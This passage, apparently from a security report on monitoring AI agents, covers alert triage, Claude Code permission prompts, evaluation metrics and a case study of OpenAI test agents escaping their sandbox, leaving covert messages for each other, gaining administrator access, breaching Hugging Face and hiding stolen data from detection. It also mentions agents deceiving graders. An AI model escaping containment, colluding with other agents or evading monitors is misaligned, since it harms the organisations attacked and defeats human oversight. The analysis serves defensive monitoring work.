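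A follow-up by Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, gives more direct evidence of fatigue. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which would double them in five hours. Yet nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. People who hear many false alarms can evidently still respond quickly to an alarm they recognise as serious.

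Reviewers may also reach the right verdict without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. A team that plans to base an exclusion on past dismissals should therefore check the reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts.

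### Permission prompts

A coding agent that asks before each action makes its user review every action. When auto mode became available as an option in March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, while an earlier post gave the figure as 93%.

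A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by habit. But people reject plans for many reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different design.

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Each tester saw one such command in place of an ordinary prompt. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% even at the start. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been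 less careful than usual.

Users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover whole interpreters, such as `python`, so the agent can do almost anything without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic's main response was to stop asking users to approve most actions. In auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, and a classifier checks riskier actions. The mode ignores users' broadest permission rules because those rules would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans.

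Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the change to auto mode, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

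The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how poorly the testers did, this makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

### What an alert should contain

The nurses in the 2015 study received many alarms as text messages that contained only the room number and the word "monitor". They had to walk to the room or guess. The credentials rule's message, "cat read ~/.aws/credentials in session 4127; parent process bash", is only slightly better, because the reviewer still has to look up what the user wanted and what the agent did next. A more useful alert for the deployment session might look like this:

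```
SEVERITY   critical: cloud keys may have left the company
REQUEST    "Get the deployment working again" (Ana, 1:58 p.m.)
EVENTS     2:00:20  cat read ~/.aws/credentials
           2:03:30  agent edited .bashrc
           2:04:00  curl connected to an unlisted host
WHY        credentials read, then outside connection within 10 minutes
UNKNOWN    who owns the host; what the agent sent
STATE      agent still running
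OPTIONS    pause the session / cancel the keys / dismiss with a reason
DEADLINE   2:09:00, then the session pauses automatically
```

The line for unknown facts shows the reviewer what to check first and discourages them from treating a neat summary as a finished investigation. Each event should link to the original record, because a summary may be wrong.

Alahmadi and colleagues likewise ask for alerts that are reliable and include both the reason they occurred and context about the organisation. Better content can reduce the workload as much as removing alerts. If it cuts the average review from ten minutes to three, the 102 alerts take about five hours instead of 17, and one reviewer can handle them. Three minutes may be too ambitious for a person, since it is roughly the target Wei and colleagues set for their automated system to resolve an alert.

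### Severity by consequence and reversibility

Many rules have a fixed severity, but the same kind of action can do very different amounts of harm. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions used a scale from 0 to 10 that combines the size of the harm with how easily someone can undo it. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A team can turn the same idea into responses:

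| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small consequence** | A bad edit to a file with saved versions: record it | Deleting an hour of unsaved work: review the same day |
| **Large consequence** | A wrong setting on a production service, with a backup: review within minutes | Sending out customer data: hold the action and call someone |

Severity should reflect the harm an action could cause, even if the action fails. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier blocked the commands before they did any harm, but the attempt still deserves urgent review because the agent may try again another way.

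Harm can also become harder to reverse over time. Cancelling stolen keys within a minute may prevent all the harm, but cancelling them the next day will not retrieve data the thief has already copied. An alert's severity should therefore determine how soon a person must answer it.

How likely the harm is matters as well. If *p* is the probability that an alert is correct, dismissing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false escalation. Escalation is cheaper when

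**p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply this formula with a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false escalation, which gives a threshold of about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%. An alert with a 1.8% chance of being correct is therefore worth escalating if missing it could mean a stolen database, but not if it could mean a few misplaced files.

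The formula needs probabilities that match reality, but Snowflake found that its model's confidence poorly predicted which sessions were harmful. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their approach only in simulations, with fixed decision rules in place of human analysts. The formula also treats each escalation separately. If a team escalates 102 alerts a day because each one passes the threshold, the people who receive them will soon be overloaded too.

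### Who responds, and what happens if nobody does

An alert should wake someone only if the possible harm is serious, waiting until morning would make it worse, and the person can act on it immediately. Even a fairly precise rule can fail this test. Under the more favourable assumptions used earlier, the rule that flags a credentials read followed by an outside connection produces about 6.6 alerts a day, 5 of them false. If agents work around the clock, about two of these alerts arrive during an eight-hour night.

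Pausing the session automatically can avoid many of these calls. Suppose the monitor pauses each flagged session at night and leaves the decision for the morning. If each paused agent waits four hours on average, the organisation loses about seven hours of agent work a night to false alerts. The monitor also pauses one harmful session roughly every two nights, so false alerts take up about 13 hours of agent work for each harmful session paused. Most organisations would accept that. They would still need to wake someone if the agent had already sent the keys, because pausing the agent does not cancel the keys.

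The people who receive alerts must be allowed to act on them. An analyst at a company that monitors other organisations told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down their communications. The researchers also recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off.

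One solution is to let any reviewer pause an agent, but let only the system's owner take actions that are harder to reverse, such as cancelling a production key. The pause has to cover every process in the agent's process tree, or a script the agent started may keep running. The owner also needs a deputy, because an escalation to one person fails when that person is asleep or on holiday.

When nobody answers an alert, the system can let the agent continue, pause it or end its process. In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode stops the agent after repeatedly blocking its actions and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user interface. Stopping is a good default for most coding tasks because someone can restart the agent, but it may cause the harm the monitor is supposed to prevent if the agent is halfway through moving a database or restoring a hospital's network. For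 such tasks, the team should decide beforehand at which points the agent can safely stop.

An alert's deadline should run until someone makes a decision. If opening the alert stops the deadline, a reviewer who opens it and then gets called away leaves the agent running with nobody responsible for it.

### Whether fewer alerts improve detection

Removing alerts improves detection only if most of the removed alerts were false and the reviewers spend the time they save on the rest. The number of harmful sessions that people find is

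**correct alerts × share read × share recognised**

The exclusions described earlier reduced false alerts from 100 to 40 a day and correct alerts from 1.8 to 1.62. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful sessions whose alerts they read.

| Situation | Share read | Share recognised | Harmful sessions found a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, no exclusions | 71% | 80% | 1.02 |
| Two reviewers, with exclusions | 100% | 80% | 1.30 |
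| Three reviewers, no exclusions | 100% | 80% | 1.44 |
| Three reviewers, with exclusions | 100% | 80% | 1.30 |
| Three reviewers, with exclusions and better reviews | 100% | 95% | 1.54 |

The exclusions immediately help the overloaded team. The team of three could already read everything, so with the exclusions it finds fewer harmful sessions unless the extra time raises its recognition rate above 89%. Layman and Roden's experiment gives little reason to expect that a lower share of false alerts alone would raise the rate that much. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen fewer prompts did about three times as well but still missed most of the dangerous commands.

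The condition is much easier to meet if the filter removes almost no correct alerts. Ndichu and colleagues report in their survey that a system by Ban and others kept 99.6% of highly critical alerts at one organisation. At that rate, recognition would only have to rise from 80% to 80.3% for the team of three to benefit. They also report that DeepCASE, which lets analysts judge groups of similar event sequences together, reduced analysts' workload by about 90%. These promising results show how well the systems sort alerts and save work, but not whether analysts then catch more attacks. Ban also co-wrote the survey. Few systems have had realistic tests in working security centres, according to the survey.

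An organisation may also use the saved time to reduce its staff. If the example organisation adds the exclusions and cuts its reviewers from three to two, it saves one salary and misses about one more harmful session a week.

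## The alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the solutions to their test tasks. People at OpenAI had noticed related activity weeks earlier, and Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion itself, so the incident is mostly a case study in triage and escalation.

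The history of OpenAI's alerts comes from its own technical report. METR (2026) reviewed the agents' behaviour independently, taking no payment though it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models. But its review mostly covered 7–13 July and left out the earlier incidents and OpenAI's investigation, so it does not confirm who received which alert.

### OpenAI's signals and the decisions on them

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They could install software from an internal package server running Artifactory. Agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving messages for each other on this server, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

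| Date | Source of the signal | Interpretation | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Not reported | An internal team | No action reported |
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | An evaluation was using the package server as a message board and a route through the network | Responders and on-call staff | Let the run continue |
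| 5 July | Alert after the package server failed | Someone had gained administrator control of the server | Incident responders | Rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI's data might be affected | Not reported | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related calls | An ExploitGym run was behaving unexpectedly | Incident responders | Stopped the evaluations |
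| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies might be investigating the same incident | Both companies | Compared evidence and confirmed the link |

The first message dates from 12 May, about two weeks before the internal team noticed the exchanges. OpenAI does not report whom that team told. The delay mattered because these agents were still in training. The model behind most of the intrusion trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that agents in one of that model's training runs shared data with each other without permission increasingly often. A prompt response in May might have ended the sessions in which this behaviour occurred and prevented some of it from becoming a habit.

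The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to learn which services they offer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the message board. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have treated the sweep as a benign trigger, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe machines. Tracing the sweep to an evaluation showed who had caused it, but the staff also needed to know whether the evaluation had stayed within its limits. The message board was good evidence that it had not. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, but OpenAI's responders apparently did not discover this until 5 July.

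By then the agents had made so many requests that the server had failed. Responders found unauthorised accounts and add-on programs, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They also blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. These repairs were sensible, but the people leading the incident response still did not know about the message board, which other staff had found eight days earlier.

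Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had fixed one flaw, but the agents were still looking for a way out and found another. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, they reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board on the rebuilt server.

### Eleven days without a reported alert

OpenAI reports no alert about the agents between 8 July, when they got back onto the internet, and midday on 19 July. The entire breach of Hugging Face happened in that period. The company's monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests.

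A monitor could have detected some of the agents' failed attempts to get out. On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three requests for outside addresses. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent from connecting to the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI does not report that either block produced an alert. Blocked attempts are especially useful signals because they can reveal what an agent is trying to do before it succeeds.

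The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. It was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, in activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. So the company discovered its role in the breach only because of this later attack, six days after the breach had ended.

Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. An agent with those credentials might interfere with the monitoring, but OpenAI does not report that any agent did so.

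Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

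Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These shared details connected the evidence much as a grouping key connects alerts, except that each company held only part of it. The companies had already been in contact on 17 July. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, but if it had, comparing their findings could have established the link three days earlier.

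### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and started investigating before OpenAI made contact, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that looks for anomalies in security records and uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. Correlating those signals flagged the compromise.

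That disclosure appeared on 16 July, and the fuller account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Two summaries of the fuller account agree that the alert's severity was too low but disagree about how well the signals had been correlated. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the system had combined the separate signals into a coherent picture of an attack but failed to raise the severity and page the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools produced signals but that nothing correlated them properly during the attack.

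Hatagale's version fits better with the company's statement that correlation flagged the compromise. Both versions could be partly right if the correlation happened late. Neither summary gives the alert's exact severity or when anyone was paged.

People at Hugging Face began to respond at most 58 hours after data first leaked from one of its machines. OpenAI dates that leak to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. According to noze, the last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

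Even a response on Sunday could have made a large difference. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on Saturday and downloaded source code nearly 33 hours later, at 00:50 on Monday. The summaries also don't state when the combined alert first existed, so it is unclear how much of this an earlier page would have prevented.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The emphasis on every day suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem. But if Hatagale is right, this alert never received a high severity, so faster paging would not have been enough, and the rules that assign severity had to change too.

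### What made the intrusion visible

Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. This is not the number of events that Hugging Face's monitor received. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), staff reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. They obtained the outside logs only while stopping the intrusion.

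Most of the actions achieved nothing, and Hatagale counts only 56 that removed data. He argues that checks on individual actions do not work against an attacker that can keep trying after thousands of failures. But those failures also make the attacker easier to detect. If Hugging Face's records contained 1,000 suspicious actions and each had an independent 0.5% chance of producing an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be over 99%, though recognising that the alert deserves attention is harder.

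SANS warns that nobody had told the model to be stealthy, so it was noisy and repetitive. Hugging Face's success in catching it is therefore weak evidence that the same system would catch a patient attacker who makes few mistakes.

The agents hid some of the data they sent by splitting it into pieces, then compressing and encrypting it. According to noze, an ordinary text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered. A rule that looks for keys in outgoing traffic would presumably have missed many of the same secrets. Both companies' records contain evidence that became useful only after someone worked out how to read it.

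Analysing the attack data took longer than it might have because commercial language models refused to do it. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. SANS gives a more modest estimate of about a day instead of three or four. A team that relies on a model for triage should check beforehand that the model will process real attack data, and have a replacement ready.

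### Four ways to lose a signal

People often describe an incident like this as a failure of monitoring, but several quite different failures can have the same result.

| Failure | What happens | Evidence in this incident | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Nothing alerts a person to the harmful activity | OpenAI reports no alert during the breach | Better records and more detection rules |
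| Signal misread | A reviewer examines the signal and underestimates it | The run continued after 27 June | More context and a stricter standard for dismissal |
| Signal not passed on | The people who could decide on a response never learn of it | OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board; Hugging Face's alert did not page anyone in time | Higher severity, automatic paging and clear ownership |
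| No authority to act | Someone understands the danger but may not stop the activity | No clear case | Permission to pause the activity |

The evidence is strongest for signals that were not passed on. At least one group at OpenAI had found the message board by the end of June, but the leaders handling the compromise in July did not know about it. OpenAI says that unexpected behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that a response may need several specialist teams. Staff may well have been unsure who should receive such a report. At Hugging Face, the corresponding gap was between the monitoring system and the on-call team.

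The decision on 27 June is the clearest case of a misread signal. OpenAI does not call it that, but accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The signal in late May is harder to classify, because the team that noticed it may have thought it harmless or may have reported it to people who did nothing.

Stopping that one evaluation in June might not have prevented the breach, since agents in later runs carried it out. Stopping it would have helped more if OpenAI had also paused similar evaluations until it understood why the agents were communicating.

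There is also good evidence that OpenAI lacked signals between 8 and 19 July. At Hugging Face, however, several tools had reacted, so Elastic's list of detection rules that match the intrusion addresses a problem that Hugging Face largely did not have.

OpenAI does not describe anyone who wanted to stop a run and was refused. Its responders took a server offline on 5 July and stopped evaluations on 19 July, so they had considerable power to act. Two details hint that their authority was less clear in June, but they are too weak to establish a failure. The on-call staff "advised" on whether to stop the run, which may mean that someone else made the decision, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity.

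OpenAI may also have lacked the technical means to stop evaluations quickly. Responders started disabling ExploitGym on the evening of 19 July (UTC) but did not fully block new runs until 20 July. The company is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across its systems.

### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that run its research, to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain more privileges. It is also setting a common minimum for what it monitors across its research environments, including network activity and changes to accounts and permissions. New controls should raise alerts when an agent tries to get around a network restriction, even if the attempt fails.

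Another addition is tripwires, which are traps that legitimate work has no reason to touch. OpenAI does not describe its own, but a typical example is a set of fake access keys that triggers an alert when anyone tries to log in with them. Such an alert can be very precise. An alert triggered when a program opens the file containing the keys would be less precise, because an agent searching a whole disk might open it by accident.

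OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. It aims to cover every use in which a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

The paged teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule existed, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds.

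Whether the pause rule would have changed the decision on 27 June depends on the alert's severity. The port-sweep alert came from a general security tool, while OpenAI describes the rule as applying to alerts from its reasoning monitor. The company is developing common severity levels under which unauthorised coordination between agents would be a reason to escalate. If these levels apply to every source of alerts, a message board like the one in June should lead to a pause.

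If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent is paused about an hour after the monitor's finding. On 19 July, a pause an hour after the alert would have stopped the agents before they read the 956 secrets, which they did two hours and 40 minutes after it. An hour would have been too slow on 11 July, when agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first obtained data from one of its machines. To prevent that, the monitor would have had to detect an earlier step.

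### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says that its current monitor, if it had been running at the time, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

There was plausibly time for an alert before the first leak from Hugging Face. Agents had reached the internet about three days earlier and set up the new message board about two and a half days earlier. OpenAI also found that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about some of their attempts to deceive the automated graders. If they reasoned as openly about the break-in, a monitor reading that reasoning would have had a good chance of recognising it.

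However, OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it revised the monitor, so its claim has the same weakness as Elastic's list of rules. OpenAI is also judging its own product, and METR did not assess the planned changes. OpenAI's report does not describe the test behind the claim or name the action that would have triggered the page.

The most important missing figure is the number of false alarms, because a monitor that paged staff about every evaluation would also have given more than a day's warning. OpenAI's retrospective reviews covered millions of rollouts, which are a model's individual attempts at a task. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one rollout in 10,000, a million rollouts would produce 100 false pages. At 30 minutes each, investigating them would take 50 hours, and every page that staff could not settle in time would pause legitimate work. The real rate might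 be far lower, but people outside the company cannot tell whether staff could take each page seriously without knowing it.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI's statement that auto-review, a model that checks risky actions in its Codex coding agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout the company tested. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and does not report how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

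A page that gave a day's warning would have protected Hugging Face only if the people who received it had paused the evaluations and kept them paused until they understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach, investigated it and let the run continue.

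## How to measure whether a monitor works

OpenAI claimed a day's warning but did not publish the number of false alarms. An organisation can count the false alarms from its own monitor. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody reviews most of the sessions that produce no alert.

### Events, sessions and incidents

Suppose an attacker's version of `deploy-tools` reaches 12 agent sessions in one month and makes them harmful, and three more sessions are harmful, each for a different, unrelated reason. The month then has 15 harmful sessions, or four incidents if an incident means all the harmful sessions with the same cause. Each harmful session contains four harmful events, for a total of 60 events. The credentials rule produces one correct alert in each of nine sessions with the package and misses the three unrelated sessions. It also produces 91 false alerts across 21 harmless sessions,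 all because of the same build script.

| Unit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Session | 9 of 15 (60%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Incident | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

Sessions are usually the best unit to count because they match the reviewers' work. *ADSAGE* (2020) describes an insider-threat detector that flags single events, but evaluates it by whole days of a user's activity because an investigator has to read at least that much to reach a decision. Counting incidents shows whether the organisation would have found out at all, since one alert about the package can lead investigators to all 12 sessions.

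Counting events matters when investigators need to reconstruct what happened. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested Velox, which looks for anomalies in provenance graphs. On one dataset, an average of 88% of the processes it flagged belonged to an attack, but its scores imply that it flagged well under 1% of the attack's processes. Such a detector can alert investigators to an attack but gives them little help in reconstructing it.

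The rule for what counts as correct can matter even more than the unit. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined 994 alarms from ThreaTrace, another detector of this kind. Only seven pointed to an item on ThreaTrace's own list of attack items, a precision of 0.7%. Under ThreaTrace's scoring rule, the precision of the same alarms was 93.8%. That rule counts every attack item within two steps of an alarm in the graph as a correct detection, and ignores false alarms within two steps of an attack item. The counts imply that 843 of the 994 alarms were false even by this rule, but precision stays high because the rule also counts 12,847 correct detections. Some of the other alarms may have been useful, since the list may be incomplete, but 93.8% does not measure the share of alarms that a reviewer would have found to be correct.

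### Recall at a fixed number of alerts

High recall is of little use if achieving it takes more alerts than the team can read. To account for this limit, an evaluator can rank each day's sessions by the monitor's suspicion score and count the harmful sessions among the top *k*, where *k* is the number of alerts the team can handle in a day.

Suppose ten harmful sessions over five days have the daily ranks 3, 12, 20, 31, 50, 64, 110, 240, 900 and 4,000. If each reviewer handles 36 alerts a day, one reviewer would reach four of these sessions, two would reach six, and three would still reach only six.

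*Facade* (2024) reports a test at Google, which has more than 100,000 employees, of a detector that ranks people by how unusual their access to documents, databases and internal sites is. Fifteen volunteers spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. With ten audits a day, Google would have found three or four of them. When the evaluation ranked single events instead, reviewers would have had to read about 270 a day to find four of the 980 attack events.

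The test assumed that auditors recognise every attacker they audit, so they could find fewer in practice. It also left out anyone audited in the previous seven days, which increased the number of attackers found by avoiding repeat audits. The detector compares people with their colleagues and does not work for AI agents in its present form, but the scoring method would work for them.

Ranking a whole day's sessions also uses information that reviewers do not have in time. At 10:00 a.m., nobody knows whether a session will be among the day's top 36. Moon and colleagues therefore distinguish such rankings from a replay in which the monitor handles events in order and decides using only the information available so far. For a realistic test, a team can choose a threshold that gave about 36 alerts a day in earlier weeks and apply it to a replay of later sessions.

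### Delay and the point of no return

Two delays separate a harmful action from the response:

**detection delay = time of the alert − time of the harmful action**

**response delay = time of the intervention − time of the alert**

The intervention comes in time if the two delays together are shorter than the time between the harmful action and the point when nobody can undo the harm. Suppose that in the harmful version of the deployment session, that point is 2:04:00 p.m., when `curl` sends the keys out. The table's assumptions are that each alert appears immediately, a person needs three minutes to respond and an automatic pause takes five seconds.

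| Alert | Time left | Person in time? | Automatic pause in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials read, 2:00:20 | 3 min 40 s | Yes | Yes |
| `.bashrc` edit, 2:03:30 | 30 s | No | Yes |
| Credentials read followed by a connection, 2:04:00 | None | No | No |

The alert on the full sequence is the most precise, but it cannot stop the transfer unless the monitor holds the connection. It may still be useful if someone can cancel the keys before the thief uses them. The evaluator should therefore set the point of no return for each kind of harm before the test, so that people don't choose a convenient one afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that if deployment makes an action irreversible, a human approval check after deployment can only document the result.

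Published delays are often measured from the end of the session, which is too late a starting point. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that, where AI labs specify a delay, a person reviews a case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends.

Average detection delay is also misleading if it leaves out the sessions the monitor missed. A monitor that catches two attacks in ten after one minute has a shorter average delay than one that catches all ten after five minutes. A better measure is the share of all harmful sessions that somebody stopped in time, counting missed ones as failures.

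### Why recall is hard to know

To calculate recall, an evaluator needs the number of harmful sessions that produced no alert. In the example organisation, the monitor flags about 100 of 10,000 sessions a day, which leaves about 9,900 without an alert.

One way to estimate how many unflagged sessions are harmful is to review a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 300 unflagged sessions and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a complication. After *n* cases without one, where *n* is above 30, the upper bound on the complication rate is 3/*n*.

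One percent of 9,900 sessions is 99 missed harmful sessions a day. The monitor catches an average of 1.8 harmful sessions a day, so its recall could be anywhere from 1.8% to 100%. If there were only 2 harmful sessions a day and the monitor caught neither, the sample would still contain neither of them about 94% of the time.

To bring the bound down to one missed session a day, reviewers would have to read about 29,700 sessions without finding any harm, which would take 4,950 hours at ten minutes each. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever they read it. If they recognise only 80% of harmful sessions, finding no harm in a sample of 300 gives a bound of about 124 missed sessions a day instead of 99.

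Reviewers learn more from a sample that concentrates on sessions where misses are likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including groups where you would expect the monitor to fail. Suppose 500 unflagged sessions a day contain both a credentials read and an outside connection. If reviewers read 300 of these over several days and find no harm, the upper bound for the group is about five missed sessions a day, but they learn nothing about the other 9,400 sessions.

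A sample of recorded sessions cannot include activity that the monitor never recorded. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing coverage separately, including whether an agent can route its traffic around the monitor.

### Planted tests

A team can measure recall more directly by planting tests, which are safe imitations of harmful actions. For example, the team can have an agent read a fake key and send it to a server the company owns. The team knows how many tests it planted, so it can easily count the ones the monitor missed.

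If the monitor catches all 50 planted actions, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%. If it misses two, its estimated miss rate is 4% and the upper bound is about 12%. These figures apply only to the kind of action planted, so a monitor that catches 50 transfers of fake keys may still miss an agent that deletes a database.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 50 actions are ten copies each of five scripts, and the monitor gives every copy the same result, the team has in effect run only five tests. Catching all five is still consistent with a miss rate as high as 45%.

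Planted actions may be easier to detect than real ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* acknowledges this about its own synthetic agents, which always showed both of the signals the detector looks for. Google's volunteers were a harder test because they chose their own methods and targets. Some of their actions, such as looking people up in the company directory, were too ordinary for either the detector or an analyst to recognise in isolation.

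Reviewers should not know which alerts are tests, because they may read those more carefully than real alerts. Someone outside the review team needs a full list of the tests, so that a test does not lead to the shutdown of a production system.

### Nine detectors tested on a self-hosted agent

A self-hosted agent runs on its user's own machine and keeps files there that influence its later behaviour. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well operating-system tools detect attacks on these files. The tests used a lightweight version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose files include `MEMORY.md` for lasting memories, `AGENTS.md` for instructions, `openclaw.json` for settings and `HEARTBEAT.md` for scheduled tasks.

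The agent has to update some of these files during normal work, so a harmful change can produce the same system records as a legitimate one.

The researchers recorded every run with inotify, fanotify, the Linux audit system, eBPF and Sysdig's system-call recorder. They accepted a run only if all five sources worked, no source dropped an event, and they could resolve at least 95% of the file paths. They also rejected any run whose combined record left out a write to the agent's own files. All 236 harmless runs met these conditions, with every relevant path resolved.

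These rules let evaluators attribute a missed attack to the detector rather than to a gap in the records. They also make the results overstate how well the detector would work on a busy machine that loses events.

The detectors that learn from examples trained on 176 of the harmless runs. The researchers used the other 60 to count false alarms. These 60 runs included coding, research questions, system operations and general office tasks. In 35 of the 55 attack runs, malicious content led the agent to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change themselves, using the agent's account. Each run counted once, however many events it contained.

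| Detector | Basis for an alert | Attacks caught, of those it could judge | False alarms, of harmless runs it could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the agent's files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | A rule written for these files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual provenance graph | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
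| Baseline for all tasks | Unusual size or timing of a write | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Baseline for each type of task | The same | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Learned from examples of writes | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree (CART) | The same | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| Sum of small trees (FIGS) | The same | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

No detector combined high recall with few false alarms. STIDE caught every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless run. The decision tree had a false-positive rate of 5%, which would still produce about 500 false alerts a day in the example organisation.

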